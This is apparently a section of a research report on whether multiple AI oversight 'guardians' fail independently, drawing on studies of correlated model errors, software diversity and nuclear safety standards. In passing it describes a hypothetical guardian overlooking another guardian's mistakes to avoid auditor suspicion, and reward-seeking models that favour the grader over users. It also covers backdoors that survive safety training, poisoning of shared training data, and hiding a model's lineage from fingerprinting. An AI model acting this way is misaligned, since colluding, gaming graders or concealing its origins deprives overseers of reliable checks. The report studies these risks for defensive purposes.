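*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates and found that they tended to err in the same direction on the same items. Across four datasets, the correlation between different models' errors was between 0.37 and 0.60. If a question is hard only because nobody knows the answer, the models' guesses should miss in different directions. An audit found possible mistakes in 5.5% of the reference answers, too few to be the main source of the correlation. The models may have learned the same wrong facts, or the questions may mislead any reader.

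Much of the dispute is about how to treat wrong answers that attract most models. Jo and colleagues gave every answer option its own difficulty, so their baseline attributes such an answer's popularity to the question itself. That is reasonable if the answer also fools people who know the subject, but if it fools only language models, it is the kind of shared blind spot an auditor wants to find.

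Joint failures matter to people who rely on the guardians even when they happen only because a case is hard. If the DNA guardian and its reviewer both mistakenly approve an order for a pathogen, the laboratory ships it, whether the order was intrinsically hard to judge or both systems had inherited the same flaw. The remedy depends on the cause. Separate base models might fix an inherited flaw, but a case that is hard for every model needs a more capable guardian, a different kind of test or a human expert. Failing together on hard cases is also not evidence that the guardians share an objective.

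Adjusting for difficulty doesn't protect against a shock that reaches every model at once, either. Zinner gave models severely conflicting instructions, which made joint failure 4.3 times as likely. The experiment doesn't show how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use, but an attacker could create one.

### The newest models

Most of these studies used models from 2025 or earlier, but *FinGREAT* (Mehra, Routledge and colleagues, October 2026) includes much stronger ones. It tested 44 models on 483 passages from companies' annual reports, asking which of 11 accounting relationships each passage described. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were the most accurate, with 35 errors each. They shared 27 of those errors, a correlation of about 0.75. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared about 2.5. If GPT-6 Astra had reviewed Claude Fable 5.1's work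 by answering the same questions, it would have been right on only 8 of the 35 passages that Fable got wrong.

In the beta-factor model from the previous section, this overlap corresponds to a common-cause share of about 77%, well above the 7–40% that Littlewood cites for hardware. But that calculation counts the difficulty of the passages as a common cause. Difficulty alone could produce the same overlap if every leading model had a 77% chance of failing on each of about 45 passages and no chance of failing on the rest. Two models would then make about 35 errors each and share about 27.

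Mehra and colleagues leave open whether the overlap comes from training data, the models' behaviour or ambiguous passages. Three accounting experts chose the accepted answers and didn't always agree, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings. It would help to check whether the experts also disagreed about the 27 passages that both models got wrong. The more they disagreed, the more likely it would be that the overlap comes from ambiguity rather than from a blind spot common to both models.

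The models also ran with their reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. More reasoning might reduce the number of shared errors, but it wouldn't necessarily make the remaining errors independent. In Kohli's experiment, asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46.

Guardians fine-tuned from one base model would probably share at least as many factual mistakes as these rivals do, but not necessarily every other weakness. Huang and Cai found that sibling models often give way to pressure on different questions, so two guardians could have the same gaps in knowledge and still respond differently to a manipulative message.

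### Finding shared errors without an answer key

All these measures require knowing the correct answers, which guardians' overseers often won't. For example, if the DNA guardian refuses an order, nobody may ever learn whether that order would have led to a weapon.

Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial solution. They pair each statement with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72", and ask two models about each statement separately. If both models accept both statements, they share an error, and an auditor can tell without doing the arithmetic. Suppose both models accept the false statement in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The auditor can then be certain of at least six shared errors. The other four go undetected because at least one model rejected the true statement, so its response looks like an ordinary confident answer.

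The researchers tried this on 15 open models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. On average, two models both accepted 13.3% of the false statements in their written answers. The check caught 30% to 78% of these shared errors, depending on the test, after the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes.

They also trained simple classifiers to judge the statements from the models' internal activations. These classifiers shared errors on 9.1% of false statements, less often than the written answers did, but only because they were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers. Many were also harder to detect, because classifiers trained on both statements in each pair often accepted the false one and rejected the true one, so their answers didn't contradict each other. Training guardians never to contradict themselves could therefore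 make checking for contradictions much less useful without making their shared errors rarer.

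## Do different developers and architectures make guardians independent?

The obvious response to shared errors is to buy each guardian from a different developer. Software engineers have tried a similar remedy since the 1970s. In N-version programming, which Eckhardt and Lee analysed, separately written programs vote and the majority output is used. The method gives its full benefit only if the programs seldom fail on the same inputs.

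### Twenty-seven versions of one program

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that condition in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities separately wrote versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

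Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave the right output more than 99% of the time. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. On two of those 1,255 inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Supporters of N-version programming, including its pioneer Algirdas Avižienis, objected that students had written the programs under a looser process than a real project would use, and that stricter acceptance tests would have caught many of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only the assumption of independence, not whether several versions are better than one, and that other experiments had also found versions failing together. The objection seems to cast more doubt on the number of faults than on their overlap. A stricter process would remove the easy faults first, and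 the remaining faults would tend to be in the parts of the problem that most people find hard.

In a later analysis of the faults, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences between the teams, such as using different programming languages, would do little to prevent joint failures. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, considered a bigger difference, in which the teams deliberately use different methods. As with a model and its checker, two programs written this way can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, provided that each method works well on the inputs that are hard for the other.

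Even when the hard inputs overlap, a mixed pair does at least as well as the average of the two unmixed pairs. If $\theta_A(x)$ and $\theta_B(x)$ are the chances that programs written by methods A and B fail on input $x$, then

$$\tfrac12\big(E[\theta_A^2] + E[\theta_B^2]\big) - E[\theta_A\theta_B] = \tfrac12 E\big[(\theta_A-\theta_B)^2\big] \ge 0.$$

Two guardians from different developers can fail together more often than two from the same developer, if that developer's models are more reliable. Suppose developer A's models fail on 2% of cases and developer B's on 10%, and all cases are equally hard. Two models that A built separately would both fail on 0.04% of cases, while a pair with one from each developer would both fail on 0.2%. But the 0.04% figure doesn't apply to two guardians fine-tuned from the same A model, because they weren't built separately. If they always failed together,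 both would fail on 2% of cases, and replacing one with a guardian from B would reduce that to 0.2%.

Littlewood and Miller's best case also requires methods that differ on purpose. AI developers mostly adopt whatever has worked for their rivals.

### Twelve language models repeat the experiment

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, replaced the students with twelve language models, including Claude 4.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. The models wrote programs for 224 programming-contest problems in five programming languages. The researchers also varied the prompt, in one version asking for an unconventional solution. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and ran the rest on about 30 tests per problem, many of them edge cases such as the largest allowed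 input.

If two programs independently fail $F_1$ and $F_2$ of $T$ tests, they are expected to share $F_1F_2/T$ failures. The observed overlap averaged 2.0 standard deviations above that level on ordinary tests and 3.4 on edge cases. Guardians matter most in unusual situations, so the higher figure for edge cases is concerning.

The researchers then simulated majority votes among three or five programs. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. If the programs had failed independently, five would have reached roughly 0.95. The table gives the share of the possible improvement that the votes achieved.

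| Programs in the vote | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 27% | 24% |
| Different models | 44% | 44% |
| Same programming language | 37% | 37% |
| Different languages | 44% | 44% |
| Same kind of prompt | 41% | 42% |
| Different kinds of prompt | 44% | 44% |

Mixing models helped most. When three programs were combined, each of the twelve models did better alongside programs from other models than alongside more of its own. Changing the programming language had little effect, as Brilliant, Knight and Leveson had expected for human teams. Changing the prompt had even less, which suggests that guardians differing only in their instructions would not be very independent.

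How much voting helped depended a good deal on which models were paired. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least correlated failures of any pair, and votes among their programs achieved 59% of the possible improvement with three programs and 69% with five. But no mixture was more reliable than the best single model, GPT-OSS, which scored 0.98. The most reliable pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1 mini, scored 0.97.

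That last result depends on the voting rule, because two weak programs can outvote a strong one. If any guardian can block an order on its own, adding a weaker one can't let more dangerous orders through, though it will probably block more harmless ones. A mixed pair could therefore be worth having when each guardian has a veto, even if it wouldn't help in a vote.

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on a grid's overall dimensions instead of how its values were arranged. Two guardians that fail on different test cases may likewise share an underlying flaw.

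The comparison with independence assumes that tests of the same kind are equally difficult, so differences in difficulty probably explain some of the shortfall. They are less likely to explain the gap between copies and mixtures, since both faced the same problems. The study did not include the strongest models then available, and contest problems are much tidier than a guardian's work.

### A different model or a different vendor?

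Two models from different companies differ in both model and vendor. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tried to separate the effects of these two differences in an experiment with 18,000 "missions", small retail and financial tasks such as applying a refund policy or checking a customer against a watchlist. One AI agent did its part and handed over to a second. Ordinary code checked whether each agent had broken a firm rule of its task, without relying on a model's output to score them.

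The first agent always ran on Mistral Small 24B. The second ran on another copy of that model, on Mistral's smaller Ministral 8B, or on Google's Gemma 3 12B. Each pairing ran 6,000 missions.

| Second agent | Its failure rate | Both failed, as a share of missions on which either failed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B (same model) | 37.2% | 90.0% | 784 |
| Ministral 8B (same vendor) | 50.8% | 73.6% | 131 |
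| Gemma 3 12B (different vendor) | 36.9% | 79.4% | 107 |

The two copies failed together on 36.3% of all missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures had been independent. Adding the second copy as a safeguard would have helped very little.

The odds ratio compares the second agent's odds of failing when the first fails with its odds when the first succeeds, and it equals 1 if the failures are independent. Unlike the share in the third column, it isn't distorted when one agent fails more often, as Ministral did. Ministral failed alone on 757 missions, which lowered its overlap. On both measures, switching to a different model reduced joint failure. Also switching to a different vendor made no reliable further difference, because the gap between 131 and 107 is within the range of chance.

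In a handoff, the first agent's mistake can cause the second's, so Bhardwaj and colleagues also ran smaller experiments with two other arrangements, in which the agents worked on the same mission without seeing each other's output. Copies of one model again failed together more than different models did. Using different vendors showed no clear effect on either measure in one arrangement. In the other, it helped according to the odds ratio but not the overlap. The researchers had predicted that using different models and using different vendors would both help, and they report that the prediction about vendors failed. They also disclose that they chose to rely on the odds ratio only after seeing the data.

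The main caveat is that changing the model also changes its strength. This is a serious problem for Ministral, which failed much more often than the model it replaced. Gemma failed about as often as the second copy of Mistral Small, so overall strength is less likely to explain its lower overlap, although the two could still be good at different tasks.

The evidence about vendors is much weaker than the evidence about models because it comes from only one substitute per vendor. Kim and colleagues, who studied hundreds of models, did find that wrong answers were somewhat more alike when models had the same developer. A small vendor effect would fit both studies. Even the different-vendor pair was extremely far from independent.

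Using a stronger model reduced joint failures more than simply using a different one. In a further 1,901 missions, the first agent ran on xAI's Grok 4.5 and the second on Mistral Small. Both agents failed on only 33 missions (1.7%), partly because better work from the first agent made the second agent's job easier. Those 33 were all the missions Grok failed, so Mistral Small never made up for a Grok failure.

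### What can be guaranteed without independence

Engineers who can't assume independence can still limit how badly several systems will do together. If $m$ agents succeed with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_m$, the chance that at least one fails is no more than the sum of their failure probabilities, so

$$P(\text{all succeed}) \ge \sum_i p_i - (m-1).$$

Three guardians that each work 90% of the time will all work at the same time at least 70% of the time, however their failures are related. This guarantee shrinks quickly as guardians are added or become less reliable. For four guardians that each work 75% of the time, it falls to zero, so they might never all work at the same time.

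With three guardians, the more important figure is often the chance that all of them fail. If each fails with probability $p = 0.1$, that chance could be anything from 0 to 0.1. Suppose auditors also measure how often each pair fails together and get $q = 0.053$, the value in the earlier example where half of all failures have a common cause. Guardian 1 fails in 10% of all cases. Guardians 2 and 3 each fail together with guardian 1 in 5.3% of all cases. Those two sets of cases must overlap by at least $2q - p = 0.006$ and can overlap by at most $q = 0.053$, so the pairwise figures still leave a wide range for the probability that all three fail. The true probability in that example was 0.050.

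Bhardwaj and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general method. A computer searches through every pattern of dependence that fits the measurements, allowing for sampling error, and reports the worst one. They tried it on four copies of a model, all four of which succeeded together on 53.3% of 717 missions. With data on pairs alone, the method guaranteed a joint success rate of at least 24.6%, and adding data on groups of three raised the guarantee to 41.2%.

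The usual shortcut is to assume a standard form of dependence and fit it to the data. In simulations where that assumption was wrong, the resulting guarantee held in 36% of trials with 250 missions but only 1% with 2,000, because the extra data made the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the true value.

The safer method requires all the systems to face the same cases, so it would work better for guardians that check one another than for guardians with separate jobs. Its guarantee covers only the kinds of missions and the model versions tested, so every update would require new measurements.

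### Flaws that only one model finds

The best evidence for mixing developers comes from a task close to the network guardian's. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the company Echo had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 search three open-source projects for security flaws. After removing duplicates and false alarms, Echo had 121 potential flaws. Of these, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three.

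Those numbers are close to what independence would produce. Suppose the projects contain $N$ flaws and each model independently finds each flaw with probability $p$. Then

$$3Np(1-p)^2 = 100, \qquad 3Np^2(1-p) = 20,$$

which gives $p = 1/6$ and $N = 288$. The expected number of flaws that all three find is $Np^3 \approx 1.3$, and Echo counted one.

A defender who used all three models would evidently find many more flaws than one who used a single model. It is less clear how much of the variety comes from having different developers, because searching a large program involves a good deal of luck, and two runs of the same model might also find different flaws.

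The count also leaves out every flaw that no model found. If the models missed flaws independently, there would be about 167 of these. A shared blind spot would add more, but they would also be missing from the data, so the overlap among the known flaws would look just as small. Echo's result is therefore encouraging about coverage but provides little evidence about shared blind spots.

### Why rival models resemble each other

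Rival developers give their models much the same target. If text follows a distribution $P$, the average pretraining loss per token is

$$H(P) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, p_\theta),$$

where $H(P)$, the unpredictability of the text itself, is the same for every model. A model can lower its loss only by bringing its probabilities closer to $P$, whatever its architecture. If two models both have an average divergence of at most $\varepsilon$, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality implies that the probabilities they give to any set of next tokens differ by at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ on average. For $\varepsilon = 0.02$ that is 0.2, and the limit shrinks as the models improve.

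This may partly explain why more accurate models make more similar mistakes. It would also explain why architecture seems to matter so little. Nogueira and colleagues studied twelve models, including dense models, which use all their weights on every token, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of them. They found correlated failures throughout.

The argument has limits because each company also has text of its own, and post-training moves models away from $P$. The bound also doesn't cover inputs unlike the training text, on which different architectures could behave very differently. An attacker would probably look for such inputs, so a different architecture might still offer some protection.

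Similar data can also push models' errors in the same direction. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models, in which at least 62% of the programs had security flaws and the models made broadly the same mistakes. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) describes language models that made live trading calls without communicating with each other. Their errors still leaned the same way, towards expecting prices to rise. Three guardians from different companies could similarly all be too ready to assume a situation is normal.

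Shared data is also a route for sabotage. Researchers have shown that planting harmful text in web-scale training sets is practical at modest cost. Several developers could collect the same planted text, so an attacker might be able to tamper with all three guardians without getting inside three companies.

When a developer trains a model on a rival's outputs, which is called distillation, that model also descends from the rival's. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama that it had trained on answers from its own R1 model. A government might therefore buy one guardian built on the Qwen version and another built on the Llama version without learning that both were trained on R1's answers. Similarly, the Alpaca examples that changed models' opinions on immigration came from an OpenAI model.

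In November 2026, Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published a report on how AI failures could spread between organisations. The university's announcement, *AI Resilience* (2026), warns that seemingly independent systems can have the same underlying weaknesses. According to Cueto (2026), *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*, the report distinguishes between concentration and correlation. Concentration means that many organisations rely on one provider, so a single disruption reaches all of them. Correlation means that separate systems fail in similar ways because they have similar data, design or decision logic, even though nothing they rely on has broken down.

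Guardians from different developers might run in the same company's data centres, and they might all misjudge the same kind of DNA order. Shared data centres are easier to find than shared misjudgments, because contracts and invoices show who supplies whom. The report draws on interviews with 36 Zurich executives and 14 outside specialists. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) points out that the report identifies possible weaknesses but doesn't measure how often they cause failures. Insurers still have a strong reason to take the problem seriously, because one weakness could produce claims from many customers at once.

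Common tests can have a similar effect. If three developers test their guardians on the same collection of fake supervisor messages, each will train its guardian until it resists those messages. All three guardians may remain vulnerable to messages the collection leaves out.

Existing standards could miss guardians' dependence on a shared model. An IEEE standard for checking software defines independence in technical, managerial and financial terms, but Ghanem argues that two organisations could meet all three conditions and still license the same model.

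### Does the market reward difference?

Buyers usually choose the most accurate model they can afford. Few would accept a less accurate one just because its mistakes differed from those of other models, so a developer that tries an unconventional method takes a risk that customers won't pay for. Competition therefore pushes developers towards the same methods and, if more accurate models make more similar errors, towards the same errors.

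Customers who combine models have the opposite interest. If three models each erred on 10% of questions, independently of one another, their majority vote would err on only 2.8%. A company could sell the combined answers at a profit, and a developer whose model made unusual errors could charge for taking part. Grok 4 had this kind of value among the forecasters.

Distillation could make that reward short-lived. If each developer trains its next model on the majority's answers, each new model may also err on about 2.8% of questions. Every customer would be better off, but the new models would all make the same errors, so a second vote among them would gain nothing. Customers can therefore pay for models that differ while distillation makes those models more alike, and a government that wants its guardians to stay different would probably have to fund that directly.

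### Safety methods with the same weak points

Developers also use similar methods to make models safe. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* checks seven such methods against seven conditions under which they might fail. The methods include training on human ratings, "debate", in which two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, and "Scientist AI", a proposal for a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals. The conditions include sudden growth in capabilities and a model that starts pretending to be well-behaved early in its development.

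Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that many of these conditions would defeat several methods, though the methods vary noticeably. Their analysis is theoretical, so it doesn't show how often such failures would happen. But they cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately gave a model a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only after a certain trigger. Training on human ratings, fine-tuning on good examples and training against attacks did not reliably remove it, even together. Three developers who each relied on a different one of these methods could all have left the same backdoor in place.

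The analysis also implies that a less reliable second safety method can be the better addition if it fails independently of the first. Suppose the first method fails 10% of the time. If the second fails 5% of the time, but only when the first has also failed, there is a 5% chance that both fail. If the second instead fails 20% of the time, independently of the first, that chance is 2%.

Fundamentally different methods are harder to adopt. Several of the seven methods fit easily into standard pretraining and post-training, and can be used together. Scientist AI would need new training methods and perhaps a new architecture, so a developer can't add it to an existing model. The methods that would make guardians most different from one another may be ones that no leading developer has ready.

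### Training that teaches models to please the grader

A shared training method could give guardians similar goals as well as similar mistakes. In reinforcement learning, a model can get a high score either by trying to do the task well or by working out what the grader rewards and producing that. The two look the same as long as the grader judges well.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to tell them apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training, and taught each one that its grader preferred one thing and its users or developers another. Versions from later in the run favoured the grader more.

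*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) develops a mathematical framework for how traits spread in such training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training tasks favour strategies that work on many of them, such as seeking reward. This is plausible because variety gives each specialised trick fewer chances to earn a reward. In 10,000 practice attempts at one kind of task, a trick that suits only that task has 10,000 chances. If the attempts are split equally among 100 kinds of task, each such trick has 100 chances, while the strategy of finding out what the grader rewards still has 10,000.

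Leading developers train their models on many kinds of task because it makes them more capable, so switching developers would not remove this pressure. A guardian's own training might be narrow, but it would probably start from a general assistant already trained on many kinds of task. The experiment covers one model from one company, so the strength of the tendency in other models is uncertain, and safety training might reduce it.

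Even if all three guardians sought reward, they would not necessarily share an objective. Each might want a high score from its own grader, and one guardian's score doesn't benefit the others. Their goals would align if one body graded all three, or if scores depended on how strictly people audited guardians in general. Each guardian would then benefit from weaker audits. Even without an agreement between the two, the training guardian could overlook the network guardian's mistakes to keep auditors from becoming suspicious of both.

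### What a change of developer removes

Ghanem divides sharing into several dimensions and estimates that using a different vendor addresses shared vendor training procedures and part of the shared model lineage, but usually not shared data. The table extends this breakdown to guardians, assuming each comes from a different leading developer.

| What guardians could share | Effect of different developers |
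|---|---|
| Base-model weights | Removes it, unless two developers license the same base model |
| A developer's private graders, written rules and staff | Removes most of it |
| Lineage through distillation | Reduces it, but rivals may have trained on one another's outputs |
| Pretraining text | Reduces it slightly, because each company adds its own data to much the same public text |
| Architecture | Leaves most of it alone, because nearly all leading models are transformers |
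| Training methods and their side effects, such as reward-seeking | Leaves most of it alone |
| Public tests, cloud providers and other suppliers | Leaves it alone unless the buyer insists on different ones |
| Cases that are hard for every model | Leaves them alone |
| Mistakes in the mandates | Leaves them alone if the same officials write all three |

Using a different developer for each of the three guardians helps most against a fault or a planted loyalty in one company's base model. Someone who altered that model would control one guardian instead of three. Using different developers helps much less if the three models have learned the same tendency from the same public text, or if every developer's training rewards that tendency.

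## How could real separation be built and checked?

A government that buys guardians from three developers gets three sets of weights, but it still has to find out how differently the guardians fail. It could measure this before choosing the models, train the models to fail differently, or require developers to disclose where their models come from. It could also give part of the work to people and ordinary software. Nuclear regulators have long expected something similar of power plants whose safety systems run on computers.

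### Choosing models by how they fail

If auditors have the correct answers to a guardian's cases, the simplest method is to give those cases to the candidate models and count how often they fail on the same ones. Auditors often don't have the answers, and *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) presents a measure that doesn't need them. It compares how two models write, on the theory that models that produce text in similar ways will also make similar mistakes.

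They collected repeated answers from 38 models, made by 20 providers, to 100 open-ended prompts. They then compared the answers with a file compressor, which saves space by exploiting patterns. Two texts with common patterns take up less space when compressed together than when compressed apart. If $C(x)$ is the compressed size of text $x$, and $xy$ is the two texts joined, the distance between them is

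$$\frac{C(xy) - \min\{C(x), C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x), C(y)\}}.$$

Suppose two answers each compress to 400 bytes. If they have nothing in common, the joined text compresses to about 800 bytes and the distance is 1. If the joined text compresses to 600 bytes, the distance is 0.5.

The length of an answer and its mix of characters also affect this distance. To remove their influence, Tieman and Markou scrambled the bytes of every answer 20 times and kept only the part of the distance that the scrambled versions couldn't predict. What remains reflects the order of the text, such as its phrasing and structure. The correction matters because without it, pairs of models that seemed more different shared slightly more errors.

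On ten unrelated benchmarks, pairs of models with a higher corrected score gave the same wrong answer less often. The average correlation was a modest −0.22, after adjusting for the models' accuracy and for how similar their answers were in meaning. It was negative on all ten benchmarks, but weakened to −0.13 or −0.11 when the researchers used stronger methods to compare meanings. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors once the researchers accounted for differences in writing. Two guardians that express different opinions could therefore still make the same mistakes.

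Tieman and Markou also scored all 501,942 possible teams of five models. By majority vote, the 200 most diverse teams gave 11.4 wrong answers and 72.4 correct answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 and 71.6 for equally accurate teams. In the diverse teams, all five members were wrong on 0.39 fewer questions per 100, which is the more relevant figure when one correct verdict is enough to stop a disaster. The gains are small partly because the models differ so little. The benchmarks had short, checkable answers, so they don't show how the measure would perform on agents that work for weeks.

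The method is cheap, and auditors don't need access to the weights. But the score depends on a model's prompt and settings as well as its training, so auditors would have to test each guardian as deployed and repeat the test after every update. If governments bought guardians based on this score, developers could raise it by changing a model's style without changing its mistakes. The score is probably best for drawing up a shortlist. Auditors could then test the shortlisted models together on real cases and use Bhardwaj and colleagues' method to calculate the highest joint failure rate consistent with the results.

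### Training for different errors

A developer might instead try to train guardians that make different mistakes. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study how far this can succeed with only one set of training data. In their setting, a training procedure produces $k$ individually accurate models that give yes-or-no verdicts. The goal is to make it unlikely that all $k$ get the same case wrong.

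If each of $k$ models is trained on a separate dataset, and one training run gets a given case wrong with probability $q$, then all $k$ models get it wrong with probability $q^k$. If the models share one dataset, the probability that they all fail depends on why the errors happen.

Some errors come from gaps in the data. Suppose one in a thousand DNA orders uses a certain trick to disguise a pathogen. A training set of 1,000 orders has a 37% chance of containing no example of it, and then no model trained on that set has any evidence of the trick. Reducing this chance to 1% takes about 4,600 orders, and 0.01% takes about 9,200. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, getting the chance of joint failure on such orders down to $\gamma$ requires the amount of data to grow in proportion to $\log(1/\gamma)$, whatever the training procedure.

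Other errors come from random choices made during training, such as the order of the examples. Repeating the training with new random choices can help with these. Cohen and colleagues prove this for procedures whose verdict on a case depends mostly on the random choices and hardly at all on which sample of data they receive. Let $\rho$ be the chance that two samples lead to different verdicts when the random choices are the same. Then, with probability at least $1-\sqrt{\rho}$, the dataset is good enough that all $k$ models fail on the case with probability at most

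$$(2q + \sqrt{\rho})^k.$$

For three models with $q = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.0001$, this limit is about 0.009. Adding the 1% chance of a bad dataset gives about 0.019, compared with 0.001 for three separate datasets. Such a small $\rho$ also requires a very large amount of data, because the amount needed grows roughly with $1/\rho^2$. Cohen and colleagues conclude that splitting the data is the better choice unless a developer needs this kind of stability for another reason. Each model then sees less data and may be less accurate, but two weaker models trained on separate halves can fail together less often than one stronger model used twice.

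A guardian developer could easily split the fine-tuning data, but this wouldn't change the base model. Cohen and colleagues note that if the base model has a blind spot, repeating only the fine-tuning generally can't fix it.

They leave the more direct approach, penalising shared errors during training, for later work. Their proofs also assume that each case has a fixed right answer, which is more realistic for a list of known pathogens than for a judgement about someone's intentions.

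### Tracing where a model came from

Before a government can give its guardians separate base models, it has to know which models are related. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, use the way models refuse harmful requests to identify related models. They run about 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts through a model and record its activations at the end of each prompt. At each layer, they subtract the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones, which gives a direction. They then average these directions over the middle layers to get the fingerprint. They compare two fingerprints by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

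The method matched all 76 derivative models tested to the correct base family out of six. Fine-tuned models scored between 0.68 and 0.93 against their originals, and models whose safety training had been broken scored about 0.5. Models trained independently scored below 0.1. A pruned Llama, from which developers had removed many of the weights, scored only about 0.3 against other versions of Llama, still well above the scores for unrelated models.

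A high score is therefore good evidence that two models have weights in common. A score near zero is much weaker evidence that they don't, because each model's internal dimensions are in an arbitrary order. Two separately trained models could refuse exactly the same requests, for the same reasons, and still have unrelated fingerprints. Their score would then be close to zero, since two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. A dishonest supplier could also hide a match by reordering a copied model's internal dimensions, which wouldn't change any of its answers. Xu and Sheng have not tested their method against deliberate attempts to defeat it. They mention another method, REEF, which measures how similarly two models arrange the same inputs internally. Reordering the dimensions wouldn't affect that measurement.

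A near-zero score also can't rule out common training text or distillation. One of the models tested was the Llama version that DeepSeek trained on answers from R1. It scored 0.53–0.63 against most other versions of Llama, so the method can detect its link to Llama. The link to R1 can't be tested this way because R1's activations have a different number of dimensions, which leaves the cosine undefined.

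Auditors need a model's weights to fingerprint it, but developers usually keep the weights secret. Xu and Sheng suggest a registry of fingerprints for approved models, or a trusted third party that holds the fingerprints and compares them in a dispute. A government buying guardians would be in a good position to insist on one of these arrangements.

Buyers can find some evidence of a model's lineage without access to its weights. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) recommends asking for a model's base family, licence and training cutoff date, and checking the answers against public files. It also counts how many tokens each family of models needs for the same text, to compare what users of different languages pay. Those counts could help to trace lineage, because fine-tuned models normally keep the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. In Amharic, the same text takes 3.8 times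 as many tokens as in English for a Qwen model and 7.7 times as many for a DeepSeek model. A guardian whose counts match Qwen's in 31 languages almost certainly has Qwen's tokenizer, though its developer might have reused only the tokenizer and trained the model from scratch.

A procurement contract could require the developer to:

- name the base model and every version between it and the guardian
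- list every model that wrote or graded its training data
- let an independent laboratory examine the weights
- give notice before an update changes any of this.

These terms would require developers to give up some secrecy. Even an honest developer couldn't give a complete answer, because text collected from the internet contains unlabelled writing by rival models. But a government would at least find out if two of its guardians had been deliberately distilled from the same teacher.

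### What nuclear regulators require

Nuclear plants have several copies of their protection systems so that one failure can't disable them all. This protects against a worn-out part but not against a programming error, because every copy contains the same error. *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) sets out how staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) review a plant's defences against such errors.

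The plant's owner has to look for faults that could disable several systems at once and analyse what each would do. For each fault, the owner must show that the plant can prevent it or limit the damage, or that the risk is insignificant. Otherwise the plant needs a diverse backup, and the owner has to document why the same fault is unlikely to affect the backup. The backup may be automatic or manual and may do a different job from the system it backs up. Operators also need displays and manual controls that don't depend on the digital system for the most critical safety functions, unless the owner can show that another approach is equally safe.

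Several details also apply well to guardians. Diverse parts must not share engineering or maintenance tools whose failure could affect all of them. For guardians, this rule would cover graders and training software. Reviewers consider systems that act when they shouldn't as well as systems that fail to act. For example, three guardians with the same fault might hold legitimate vaccine orders, disconnect hospitals and pause harmless training runs in the same week.

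The NRC accepts exhaustive testing as an alternative to diversity, but only for designs simple enough to test with every possible combination and sequence of inputs. A language model could never qualify, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ possible messages of just ten tokens. A small program that counts how many machines a guardian has disconnected might well be simple enough.

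The NRC uses the six categories of diversity from Preckshot's *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (1994). Each has a plausible equivalent for guardians.

| Category | In a power plant | For guardians |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Analogue and digital systems | A language model and an ordinary program |
| Equipment | Different manufacturers | Base models from different developers |
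| Functional | Different control logic or ways of acting | One system judges a DNA order, another limits how much any customer can buy |
| Human | Separate design and testing teams | Different people write the mandates and graders |
| Signal | Sensors that measure different physical effects | One system reads a data centre's logs, another its electricity meter |
| Software | Different algorithms | Different training methods |

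The NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2010) describes three acceptable ways to combine these categories, drawn from practice in several industries and countries. The first uses fundamentally different technologies, as at Sizewell in Britain, where an analogue system backs up a computerised one. The second uses different approaches within one technology, as at Olkiluoto in Finland, where the main system runs on ordinary processors and the backup on programmable chips. The third uses variations on one approach, such as two makes of processor.

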